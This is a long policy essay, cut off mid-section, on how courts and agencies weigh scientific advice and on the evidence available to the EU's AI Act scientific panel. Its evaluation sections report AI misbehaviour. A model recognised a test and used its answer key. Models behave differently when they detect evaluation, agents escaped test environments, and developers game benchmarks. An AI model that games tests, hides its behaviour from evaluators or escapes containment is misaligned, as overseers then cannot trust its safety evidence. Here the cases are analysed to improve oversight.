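The leading case, *Pfizer* (T-13/99), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster. Denmark banned it in January 1998, fearing that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. The EU's committee on animal nutrition looked at the Danish evidence and saw no immediate risk to public health. That December, national ministers in the Council banned the additive across the EU anyway.

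Pfizer was the world's only producer, according to *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the case. Another group of EU scientists was due to report on antibiotic resistance in mid-1999, but the ministers didn't wait for the report. Pfizer sued, claiming among other things that the Council had misjudged the risk and misused the precautionary principle, which lets officials act on a serious danger before the science is certain. The court rejected all these claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

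The judgment, from September 2002, lets EU institutions disregard a scientific opinion if they explain specifically why. Their reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The Council met this standard because it cited data in the committee's own report and the work of other expert bodies, including the World Health Organization. The judges checked whether the Council's reasoning was coherent, without deciding whether virginiamycin was dangerous. They also stressed that scientists have no political responsibility for the outcome, so officials may reach a different conclusion.

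Another manufacturer, Alpharma, lost a parallel case over a different antibiotic, on which the nutrition committee had given no up-to-date opinion. The court accepted the lack of a current opinion only as an exception, because other scientific work was available. Officials therefore take a legal risk if they avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it.

### Judges can examine the opinion too

In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), a dispute over old slimming drugs, the Court of First Instance said it could not replace the medicines committee's assessment with its own. It could check whether the committee had followed its procedure, whether the committee's opinion was consistent, and whether a reader could follow its reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

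According to the Court of First Instance's press release, the committee had turned against the drugs on data "strictly identical" to those it had used before. The committee argued that doctors now expected obesity treatments to work in the long term, but the judges wanted new evidence for that change of view.

The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003, but only because the Commission lacked the power to withdraw these licences. It did not rule on the lower court's treatment of the science, which makes *Artegodan* a weaker precedent than people sometimes assume. Artegodan, one of the manufacturers, resumed sales that November and later claimed about €1.65 million for its losses, without success.

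Judges may also ask whether the experts knew enough about the subject. In 1991 the Court of Justice annulled a decision on whether a Munich university could import an electron microscope duty-free, because nobody in the Commission's expert group had the necessary knowledge of the fields in which the university would use it.

### If the Commission ignored the AI panel

No court has yet ruled on advice from the AI Act's scientific panel, so what follows is an inference from these older cases.

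Suppose the panel advises that a model doesn't carry systemic risk, and the Commission classifies it as one that does. The provider could challenge the decision and cite *Pfizer*. The Commission would then need reasons of the same scientific quality as the panel's advice, such as a documented evaluation by the AI Office's own specialists. It might reply that *Pfizer* concerned a committee that officials had consulted, whereas the panel can also give opinions that nobody requested. That would probably not help much, because the Commission must give reasons for a decision that burdens a company anyway, and judges would expect it to answer the strongest scientific objection on file. If the case involved a fine, the judges could also change the amount.

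If the panel warns that a model is dangerous and the Commission does nothing, the provider has no reason to sue, and people who fear the model would struggle to show that the inaction affects them directly enough to bring a case. The groups that challenged the glyphosate renewal were able to use a special procedure for environmental law, which generally doesn't cover AI.

The courts therefore probably give more protection to an opinion that clears a model than to one that condemns it. The threat of litigation still gives the panel some influence, because the Commission will want scientific support on file before it fines a large company. If the panel refused to give that support, officials might reconsider the fine.

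### When an expert's other work undoes a decision

EU institutions have to treat people impartially. A court can annul a decision if the circumstances would give an outsider legitimate doubts about an expert's impartiality, even if the company challenging the decision doesn't prove that the expert was biased.

Pharma Mar, a Spanish company, relied on this rule after the Commission refused to license its cancer drug Aplidin in 2018. The General Court annulled the refusal two years later, partly because experts who had advised EMA's committee worked at a university hospital with a unit in the medicines business. Germany and Estonia appealed. In June 2023 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside and sent the case back, holding that one such unit did not make the whole hospital a pharmaceutical company. EMA could have lost many of its cancer specialists under the opposite ruling, since they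 often work at this kind of hospital.

The next case went against the agency. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), D&A Pharma, a small French company, had applied for a licence for Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee gave a negative opinion in October 2019, and the company asked for a re-examination. The committee convened an ad hoc group of experts for this, although EMA had a standing advisory group on psychiatry. The second opinion was also negative, and the Commission refused the licence in July 2020. The company argued that two of the ad hoc experts were not impartial.

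EMA's policy at the time treated current ties to industry in different ways:

- An expert who gave a company general advice, or advice on several medicines, could not join such a group at all.
- An expert who advised on a single medicine could join, but had to stay out of procedures on that medicine.
- An expert who led a company's clinical trial could discuss the medicine in question, but not take part in the final deliberations or vote.

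The policy's separate rule for rival products applied only when a medicine had one or two competitors, and it restricted only people in leading roles, such as chairs and rapporteurs. An ordinary member of an expert group could therefore advise a company on its drug for alcohol dependence and also help assess a competing drug.

The General Court had found nothing wrong, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal. EMA could not rely on having followed its own policy, because the policy left room for legitimate doubt about experts with interests in rival products. A conflict of interest in the expert group was enough to undo the decision, even though the group had only advised a committee that advised the Commission. The judgment did not establish that Hopveus worked, or that either expert had acted unfairly.

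### EFSA's independence policy and its critics

EFSA's early critics worried about "revolving doors", meaning moves between the agency and the industry it assesses. By 2012 the European Ombudsman, the European Parliament and the EU's Court of Auditors had all told it to improve. EFSA introduced an independence policy that year, replaced it in 2017 and added detailed rules in 2018.

In *Independence and transparency policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, a study for the European Parliament, Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi (2023) judge EFSA's independence policy favourably overall. Experts declare their interests, and EFSA reviews those from the past five years. If private money exceeds 25% of an expert's research budget, EFSA imposes a two-year cooling-off period. For example, a toxicologist with a €400,000 research budget could accept €90,000 (22.5%) from companies and still serve,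 but accepting €110,000 (27.5%) would mean a two-year wait.

The main complaint is that EFSA checks these interests only against the remit of the expert's own panel, not against everything the agency does. A scientist who advises a maker of food packaging might therefore pass the check for a panel on animal health. The European Parliament has criticised this narrow scope. Vos and colleagues see the problem, but warn that a wider check could exclude scientists EFSA needs.

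They also find some smaller gaps:

- EFSA has no specific rule requiring academics to declare the money their universities receive from commercial partners, while EMA and the chemicals agency ECHA have more detailed rules.
- Representatives of national bodies on its Advisory Forum submit declarations that EFSA doesn't screen.
- EFSA can grant waivers to members of working groups, but its criteria are unclear and it doesn't have to publish the waivers.

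The first gap matters because professors who receive nothing from industry themselves may still know that their department would suffer if a donor left. Waivers are risky because EFSA may use them most where independent specialists are scarce, and where outsiders would also find it hardest to tell whether a conflicted expert had changed the result.

### Opening the companies' studies

Conflict-of-interest rules help people decide which advisers to trust. Publishing the evidence behind the advice lets some people check the reasoning themselves, so the advice depends less on trust.

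The glyphosate dispute pushed EFSA in this direction. Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament asked for the unpublished cancer studies that manufacturers had submitted, and EFSA withheld the parts it considered commercially sensitive. In March 2019 the General Court annulled that refusal. The court ruled that the studies were information about emissions into the environment, and EU law puts the public's interest in disclosing such information above commercial interests.

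Regulation 2019/1381, which the Commission proposed before the Hautala judgment, has applied since March 2021 and makes publication routine. According to Vos and colleagues, EFSA now publishes the non-confidential version of a company's studies online once it has a valid application, well before it gives an opinion. They know of no other EU agency that does this systematically.

Companies must also notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application. Otherwise a manufacturer could run ten studies and submit the three with the best results, and readers of the published studies would think they were seeing all of them. To keep information confidential, a company has to show that disclosure would harm it significantly. EFSA presumes that the harm would not be significant if the possible damage is below 5% of the company's annual turnover.

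Agencies sometimes have to disclose which expert gave which advice. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled for ClientEarth and PAN Europe, two campaign groups that wanted to know which outside expert had made each comment on EFSA's draft pesticide guidance. A list of names alone would not have let them check whether anyone with a link to industry had argued for weaker tests.

Publishing the safety studies did not prevent another deadlock over glyphosate in 2023. Access to mouse studies won't change the minds of people who object to industrial farming. But independent toxicologists can now repeat the analysis, and EFSA can answer specific criticisms instead of defending secrecy. The AI Act contains no comparable duty for AI companies to publish their safety tests.

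### What ties to AI companies may panel members have?

The European Commission's 2025 regulation bars members of the scientific panel from working for, or having a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term if this could affect their independence. Without that last condition, the rule would exclude nearly every researcher in the field, because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with its provider.

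Members must also declare any other interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close relatives, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

| | EFSA's experts, 2023 | AI Act's scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Current ties | Compared with the remit of the expert's panel | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence |
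| Past ties | Five years | No fixed period |
| Company money for research | Two-year wait above 25% of the budget | No fixed limit |

The AI rule is stricter than EMA's old policy on current ties, because a member can't advise one AI company and assess its competitor. It is looser on past ties, because someone could join the panel days after leaving an AI company. The rule also doesn't mention shares, which former employees of technology companies often keep. Shares would have to appear in the declaration, though, and the Commission could still reject a candidate over them.

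At least three of the 60 people on the European Commission's list of members used to work for leading AI companies. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton worked for OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls for Google DeepMind. At least four others have worked for organisations that evaluate AI models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, where Charlotte Stix has also worked, Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. These figures are based only on well-known careers, so a full count of industry links would also have to include the grants, shares and consulting work in all 60 declarations.

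Panel members' links to AI companies don't show that their advice is biased, and a former employee may be harsher on a company than an outsider would be. Evaluators raise a different problem because they often depend on AI companies for early access to models. Apollo Research, for example, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. Read literally, the panel's independence rule covers a contract between a company and a panel member, but not one between the company and the member's employer.

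Before the Commission drew up the rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, warned it in a letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. The AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. ICCL considers this impossible in a field with so much company money and wants the Commission to exclude anyone with a conflict. Citing *D&A Pharma*, it predicts that AI companies will successfully challenge decisions if the panel isn't objectively impartial.

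That prediction is plausible when a decision relies on the panel's advice. If a rapporteur who owned shares in a company's main rival wrote the panel's opinion, and the Commission then fined the company, its lawyers would probably raise the shareholding first. A job that a member left ten years ago would be a much weaker argument. The law gives the Commission little guidance on cases between these two.

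### Keeping people with recent knowledge

A few companies train the most capable models, and they publish less about their methods than academics do. If the Commission had applied EFSA's five-year period as an outright ban when it appointed the panel in June 2026, it would have excluded anyone who had worked at an AI company since June 2021. ChatGPT appeared more than a year after that date, so the panel would have had nobody who had helped build the chatbots it advises on. ICCL replies that Europe already funds excellent academics, and suggests that experts with conflicts of interest could join the Advisory Forum instead.

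A shorter cooling-off period would be a compromise. Two years would have excluded Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, but not people who had left before June 2024. The right length depends on what the rule is for. A long wait may make an expert's knowledge obsolete before it removes the conflict of interest, because knowledge of how a company trains its models can be out of date within months, while loyalty to former colleagues may fade slowly.

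Recusal, in which a member stays out of particular cases, loses less expertise. The Commission already has to consider conflicts when it chooses a rapporteur. But recusal would make qualified alerts harder to issue, because they need 31 votes however many members take part. If 10 of the 60 members stood aside, 31 of the remaining 50 would have to agree, or 62%. If 20 did, the share would rise to 77.5%. The panel would therefore find it harder to issue an alert about an AI company with many former employees and research partners among its members than about one with none. The regulation doesn't say whether conflicted members may vote on alerts, but the panel's rules of procedure may settle it.

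Hearings are another way to use this knowledge. EFSA lets experts with interests answer questions without joining the panel. They have to declare those interests, but EFSA doesn't screen the declarations. The AI panel can also hold hearings. An engineer who works on safety at an AI company could explain how a monitoring system fails and then leave before the members discuss what to recommend. The panel would still have to judge what the engineer had left out.

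Disclosure is the least burdensome rule, but readers learn from it only that a conflict exists, not how far to discount the advice. A long list of small grants may look worse than one large shareholding. Disclosure works better with recusal, because outsiders can check whether a member who declared an interest in a company also wrote the opinion about it.

Public funding addresses the cause of conflicts of interest more directly. Researchers who want to study large models need expensive computing power and access to the models, and companies can provide both. If public bodies paid for these instead, fewer academics would have conflicts. But this would take years and wouldn't give academics the inside knowledge they lack. The Commission can get some of that knowledge through its legal power to demand a company's files.

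### Independence from governments

Experts with no ties to industry may still depend on the government that appoints them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, members of the AI panel must neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. The regulation doesn't list unwelcome advice as a ground for dismissal, but the Commission could decline to renew a member's term.

EFSA's policy is less explicit about governments. Vos and colleagues point out that its definition of a conflict doesn't mention national interests or political pressure. They expect the problem to grow as national organisations do more of the preparatory work for EFSA's opinions.

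The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models, came under much more direct political control in 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His past job at an AI company was therefore a political problem as well as a possible conflict of interest. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

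In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. According to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. A presidential order that month had set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and let the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Republican senator Ted Budd objected, asking the White House in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the centre publish as far as possible, because other researchers build on its findings.

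Some secrecy is as defensible here as for the AI panel's alerts, but the halt was not complete. The centre's web page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. If the centre kept publishing findings about Chinese models while withholding those about American ones, readers would have reason to suspect that the government was choosing results to support its position, even if each assessment was accurate.

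By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that officials had been asked to report to a White House office informally. Critics fear that the government could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain more prominence and money. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

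The critics have the stronger case on public trust, but distance from the White House had not given the centre much influence either. Transformer reports that the centre tested Anthropic's most capable models days before the government restricted their export, and that the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. The president's advisers and several business leaders had more influence on it.

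Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers and is close to the government, too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Yet it appears to have more influence than the American centre. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about their models that list weaknesses the institute found. The institute has more than three times the centre's staff, which probably explains part of the difference. Close contact with ministers seems compatible with credible testing if the testers keep their jobs and can publish what they find.

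A bill before the US Congress in the summer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American centre's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for a president to dismantle the centre, though officials could still ignore its results. The bill also calls for a study of whether to separate the centre from the standards institute that houses it. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, because officials whose main mission is economic growth may not always want to hear that a product is unsafe. Europe's food authorities were also responsible for both economic growth and safety before mad cow disease.

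## Can evidence about AI risk carry the same authority as evidence about drugs and pesticides?

An expert with no ties to industry or government can still give weak advice if the evidence is poor. Scientists who assess drugs and pesticides work from evidence that companies must by law produce in a set form. The AI Act's scientific panel has less evidence to work from, partly because the law requires less and partly because nobody yet knows how to produce comparable evidence for AI.

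### What the assessors have in front of them

Since July 2003, companies applying to sell a new medicine in the EU have had to present their evidence in a common international format, according to EUPATI's patient guide *Format of the Submission*. Pesticide makers submit a technical dossier, and the European Commission (2011) required them to follow set test guidelines where relevant. *Toxicology*, a guide from the British regulator HSE, names the international guidelines and laboratory standards that apply to toxicology studies. These standards give toxicologists less reason to argue about how a study should have been run, though they may still disagree about what its results mean.

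If data are missing, EFSA can pause the deadline for its review while the company supplies them, according to EFSA's *Pesticide active substance and MRL application procedures*. The company can't sell a new substance in the meantime, so it has a strong reason to provide the data.

Under the voluntary code of practice, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an AI company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to put a model with systemic risk on the market, but it must first carry out a full risk assessment and send the Office a report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company must also bring in independent evaluators unless it can't find any after reasonable efforts or the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe.

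A drug also has a fixed chemical composition, whereas developers update and retrain AI systems, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out. If a manufacturer significantly changes a medicine's formulation, regulators review it again before sale, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that major changes to AI models might need something similar.

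| | Drugs and pesticides | General-purpose AI models | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | Required dossier in a set form | The provider's own assessment and report | Law |
| Permission to sell | Required | No general approval | Law |
| Who can see the data | Regulators see the dossier; EFSA publishes the non-confidential part | Companies hold most of it | Law |
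| Test methods | Established guidelines for many studies | Few agreed standards | Science |
| Stability of the product | Mostly fixed | Frequent updates | Science |
| Past outcomes for checking predictions | Often decades of use | A short record, and none for the worst risks | Science |

Legislators could remove the legal differences by requiring a standard dossier for AI models and forbidding release until the AI Office had reviewed it. But the approval would be only as reliable as the tests in the dossier. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compares AI risk modeling with insurance, where analysts can check a model of flood risk against flood records. AI researchers have no equivalent records for most of the risks they worry about.

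### What makes a model test informative?

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) offer four criteria for an evaluation: it should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, concern the risk in question, and meet the standards of measurement science. Several of the authors work for the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre but wrote in a personal capacity.

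HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which piece of code to examine. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that succeeds may still struggle without it. BountyBench is closer to the work of human security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to cost the most. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the result is worrying or unclear.

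This would save money on weak models, but the most capable ones will probably pass the easy test, so the regulator will still need the expensive tests in the cases that matter most. Mougan and colleagues also concede that there is no settled method for deciding how much testing is enough.

Test scores may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

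### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 300 tasks in which it could break out of its test environment, and it never does. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of 300 clean runs in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That sounds reassuring, but a rate of 1% would still produce 10,000 failures in a million runs, and companies can run a popular agent far more often than that.

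As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/*n*. To show that an agent fails less than once in a million runs, an evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure.

Drug trials, like AI evaluations, can miss rare harms. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be nearly 1%. EMA's committee recognised a possible link between AstraZeneca's vaccine and rare blood clots only after about 20 million people had received it. AI evaluators have an advantage, since repeating a computer task 300,000 times costs much less than recruiting 300,000 patients.

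The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and representative. If the 300 runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent always did the same thing in a given scenario, the evaluator would have only 30 separate observations, and the upper limit would be about 10%. Testing more scenarios can fix this, but it doesn't help if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested.

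### When a model recognises the test

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the test it was taking, BrowseComp, which was meant to measure skill at web research, then found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects this and similar reports. Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding test and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations with users.

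Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour under test minus its rate in ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is

5% − (−20%) = 25%,

so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it. Averaging more results doesn't reveal the problem. For instance, one model might fail in 10% of all runs whatever the setting, while another never fails in runs that look like tests and fails in 20% of those that look like ordinary use. If half the runs are of each kind, both models score 10%.

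An evaluation can still be useful if the agent recognises some of the tasks as tests. If it recognised 26% of the 300 tasks and the evaluator discarded those 78, the other 222 clean runs would give an upper limit of about 1.3%. But the evaluator would have to know which runs to discard, and the remaining runs would have to be typical. Tasks that offer an obvious chance to escape are probably easier to recognise as tests than routine ones, so discarding the recognised tasks could remove the ones the evaluator most needed.

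Researchers have not settled how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. When OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, the model acted covertly more often. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on other models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. The size and even the direction of the effect seem to vary between models, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case from an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

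Test recognition mostly weakens evidence that a model is safe. A model that breaks into a computer during a test is capable of doing so, whether or not it recognized the test. Tests can therefore provide stronger support for a qualified alert than for an opinion that clears a model, although the courts probably give the clearing opinion more protection.

### How far do AI experts disagree?

When tests can't settle a question, regulators have to rely on experts' judgment, and experts give very different answers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is so far above the median that a minority must have given much higher figures.

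O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% put existential risks first. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation or job losses. But a campaigner could quote either figure as the view of the field.

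*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, the scientific panel's chair and vice-chair, are co-authors. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk, with each expert covering only the subjects they knew. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more, assuming that governments and companies took no additional measures. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%, falling to about 12% when they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions.

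"Catastrophe" here included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, a much lower threshold than extinction. Forecasters in tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

After three rounds, the experts still differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of past cases from which to estimate a rate. The experts' disagreement over who should be responsible for a risk was more about values, so more data would not settle it. The sample may overrepresent worried experts, since some experts nominated themselves and worried people have more reason to answer a long survey about AI risk.

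*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts who know least about AI safety research are the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the research may make experts more concerned, or concerned experts may be more likely to read it, so differences in knowledge don't clearly explain the split either.

The evidence varies a lot between AI risks, so a single verdict on all of them would be misleading. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records collected by the OECD up to August 2026, rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong. The evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgment. A panel that warns about AI-assisted fraud can point to victims, much as a drug regulator can point to patients with side effects. If it warns about loss of control, it must rely more on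 tests and on whether people trust its members.

### Act early on weak evidence, or late on strong evidence?

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for conclusive data the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that are ineffective or harmful and can be hard to remove. If it waits, AI may cause harm first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version of this argument, which includes the warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it too late to respond.

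In 2025 several AI developers released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, as the Council did when it banned the antibiotic at issue in *Pfizer*.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against setting the standard of proof too high. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore think the first rules on AI should aim to produce evidence, for example by helping regulators identify and study risks.

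A duty to report test results is a good way to reduce the dilemma, because it does limited damage if the danger turns out to be small. It doesn't remove the dilemma, because tests cost money and may require access to a company's most sensitive systems. Mougan and colleagues therefore want regulators to weigh the burden of testing against what they would learn. A government can also keep commissioning studies to avoid a decision. At some point the AI Office will have to decide, while its experts are still unsure, whether to restrict a model.

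### Should advisers show their disagreements?

Some people think advisers should settle their differences in private and publish one confident conclusion. Haas's work gives this view some support, since experts who share a diagnosis should have more influence on governments. Divided advice also lets ministers choose the experts they prefer, as they could with glyphosate after EFSA contradicted the WHO's cancer agency. If the AI panel reported that its members' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe ranged from zero to 50%, a minister who disliked regulation would cite the lowest estimate.

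Others think that trust depends on admitting disagreement. British ministers' assurances that beef was safe did lasting damage to public trust in official advice once people began to die. A panel that hides a split also risks a member revealing it later. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe conceal the uncertainty and diversity of views that are normal in science.

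Experiments suggest that the way advisers express uncertainty affects public trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a range of numbers.

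In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested messages about Covid-19 vaccines on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. People who read a plain description of a vaccine's drawbacks became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance reduced trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. So an adviser who wants people to follow one recommendation may have a reason to be less open, even though this could reduce trust in the next one.

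*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that reporting error ranges usually did no harm, whereas reporting that experts contradicted one another often did. This is awkward for AI advisers, because their uncertainty comes largely from disagreement between experts.

A panel could reduce the damage by explaining exactly what its members disagree about. It might report that a model had no failures in 300 runs, that all members accept that its failure rate under test conditions is at most 1%, and that they disagree over whether the model recognised the tests. Unlike a bare statement that "experts are divided", this would show readers that the dispute is narrow and what evidence would settle it. However, none of these studies dealt with officials who receive advice on AI, and such officials may care less about a panel's tone than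 about whether its advice would stand up in court.

### How AI advice could gain authority quickly

Toxicologists took decades to build their test guidelines and records. AI advisers might need less time, because computer tests are quick to repeat and companies already log much of what their models do.

Incident reports are the most obvious source of evidence about AI risk. The escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed in 2026 were evidence of what agents had done to other companies' systems, so they didn't depend on forecasts. To turn such reports into a failure rate, the AI Office would need to know how often the agents ran, because ten escapes in a thousand runs call for a very different response from ten in ten million.

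Common standards for evaluators would help too. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presented a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence at a workshop in July 2026. Laboratory standards in toxicology let regulators rely on a study without knowing the people who ran it, and the scoring system would do part of the same job. Randomised trials could also check individual steps of a risk estimate, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests comparing their results with the risk model's assumptions.

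Better access could ease the problem of test recognition. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They might see unreleased models, incident records and logs of how staff use the models. They could compare an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour at work, as the evaluation differential requires. The workshop will also discuss what evaluators may publish and when a company may redact their findings. Those terms will matter because outsiders will have to take the results on trust if the evaluators can't show their evidence.

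Even so, evidence about AI may lose its value faster than evidence about chemicals. A pesticide test stays valid after the manufacturer has read the guideline, but a published AI test can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers introduce benchmarks, developers game them, and models saturate them. Results for one model may also be of little use in assessing its successor a few months later.

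Advisers on cyberattacks and fraud could overcome these problems fairly soon, because incidents keep occurring and regulators can check predictions against them. The most convincing evidence about loss of control would be a major incident, which nobody wants to wait for. Advisers will therefore have to rely on smaller failures, such as AI systems escaping test environments, and persuade officials that these are relevant to the larger danger.

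## Does government involvement strengthen or weaken international scientific reports on AI?

When experts disagree as much as they do about AI risk, almost any government can find a scientist who supports what it already wants to do. An international report makes this harder because it gives every government the same account of the evidence. Governments are more likely to use a report if they were involved in producing it, but they may also remove findings they dislike. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can damage a report's scientific credibility, while too little can make it irrelevant to policymakers.

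The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments the most control, because they approve its summaries line by line. Experts write the International AI Safety Report, and government nominees comment on it. Governments appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the "UN panel") but have no say over what the members write.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
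|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate authors, and a bureau that governments elect selects them | The British government chose the chair, who leads over 100 experts | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints it |
| Who controls the text | Scientists write the chapters; governments approve the summary | The experts | The 40 members |
| Who runs the secretariat | The World Meteorological Organization hosts it | Britain's AI Security Institute | The UN's digital technology office, with staff from other UN bodies |
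| How often it reports | Every six to seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year from 2027, with briefs when needed |

### What line-by-line approval did to the climate summaries

IPCC scientists write chapters that run to thousands of pages, and then a much shorter summary for policymakers. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, but they must all agree on every sentence of the summary. The scientists attend these negotiations and can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, so a delegate can get a finding softened or deleted but can't easily insert a false one.

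The best-known deletions happened in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved a summary on how to reduce emissions. They removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some fast-growing economies feared that negotiators would use the groups to decide which countries had to cut emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject. The deleted material stayed in the full report, where far fewer ministers would see it.

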